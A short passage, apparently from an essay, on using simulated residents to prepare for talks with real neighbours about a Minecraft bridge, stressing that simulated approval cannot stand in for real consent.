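Simulated residents could still help an operator prepare for a discussion. If a simulated response raises the question of whether something blocks the way between Orchard Close and Mill Lane, the operator can send someone to look. The operator learns little from a lack of objections, because these models are too likely to produce agreement and probably have no information about the wall. Simulated approval also can't replace the real residents' consent.

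Sometimes the operator can bring the real people into the copy. The Minecraft administrator could invite the neighbours onto the private server to walk across the bridge and see how it looks from their own houses. If they ask for it to be moved ten blocks downstream, the agent could prepare a new version for testing. They still won't know how many strangers will use the bridge once it is on the live server, so they may change their minds later.
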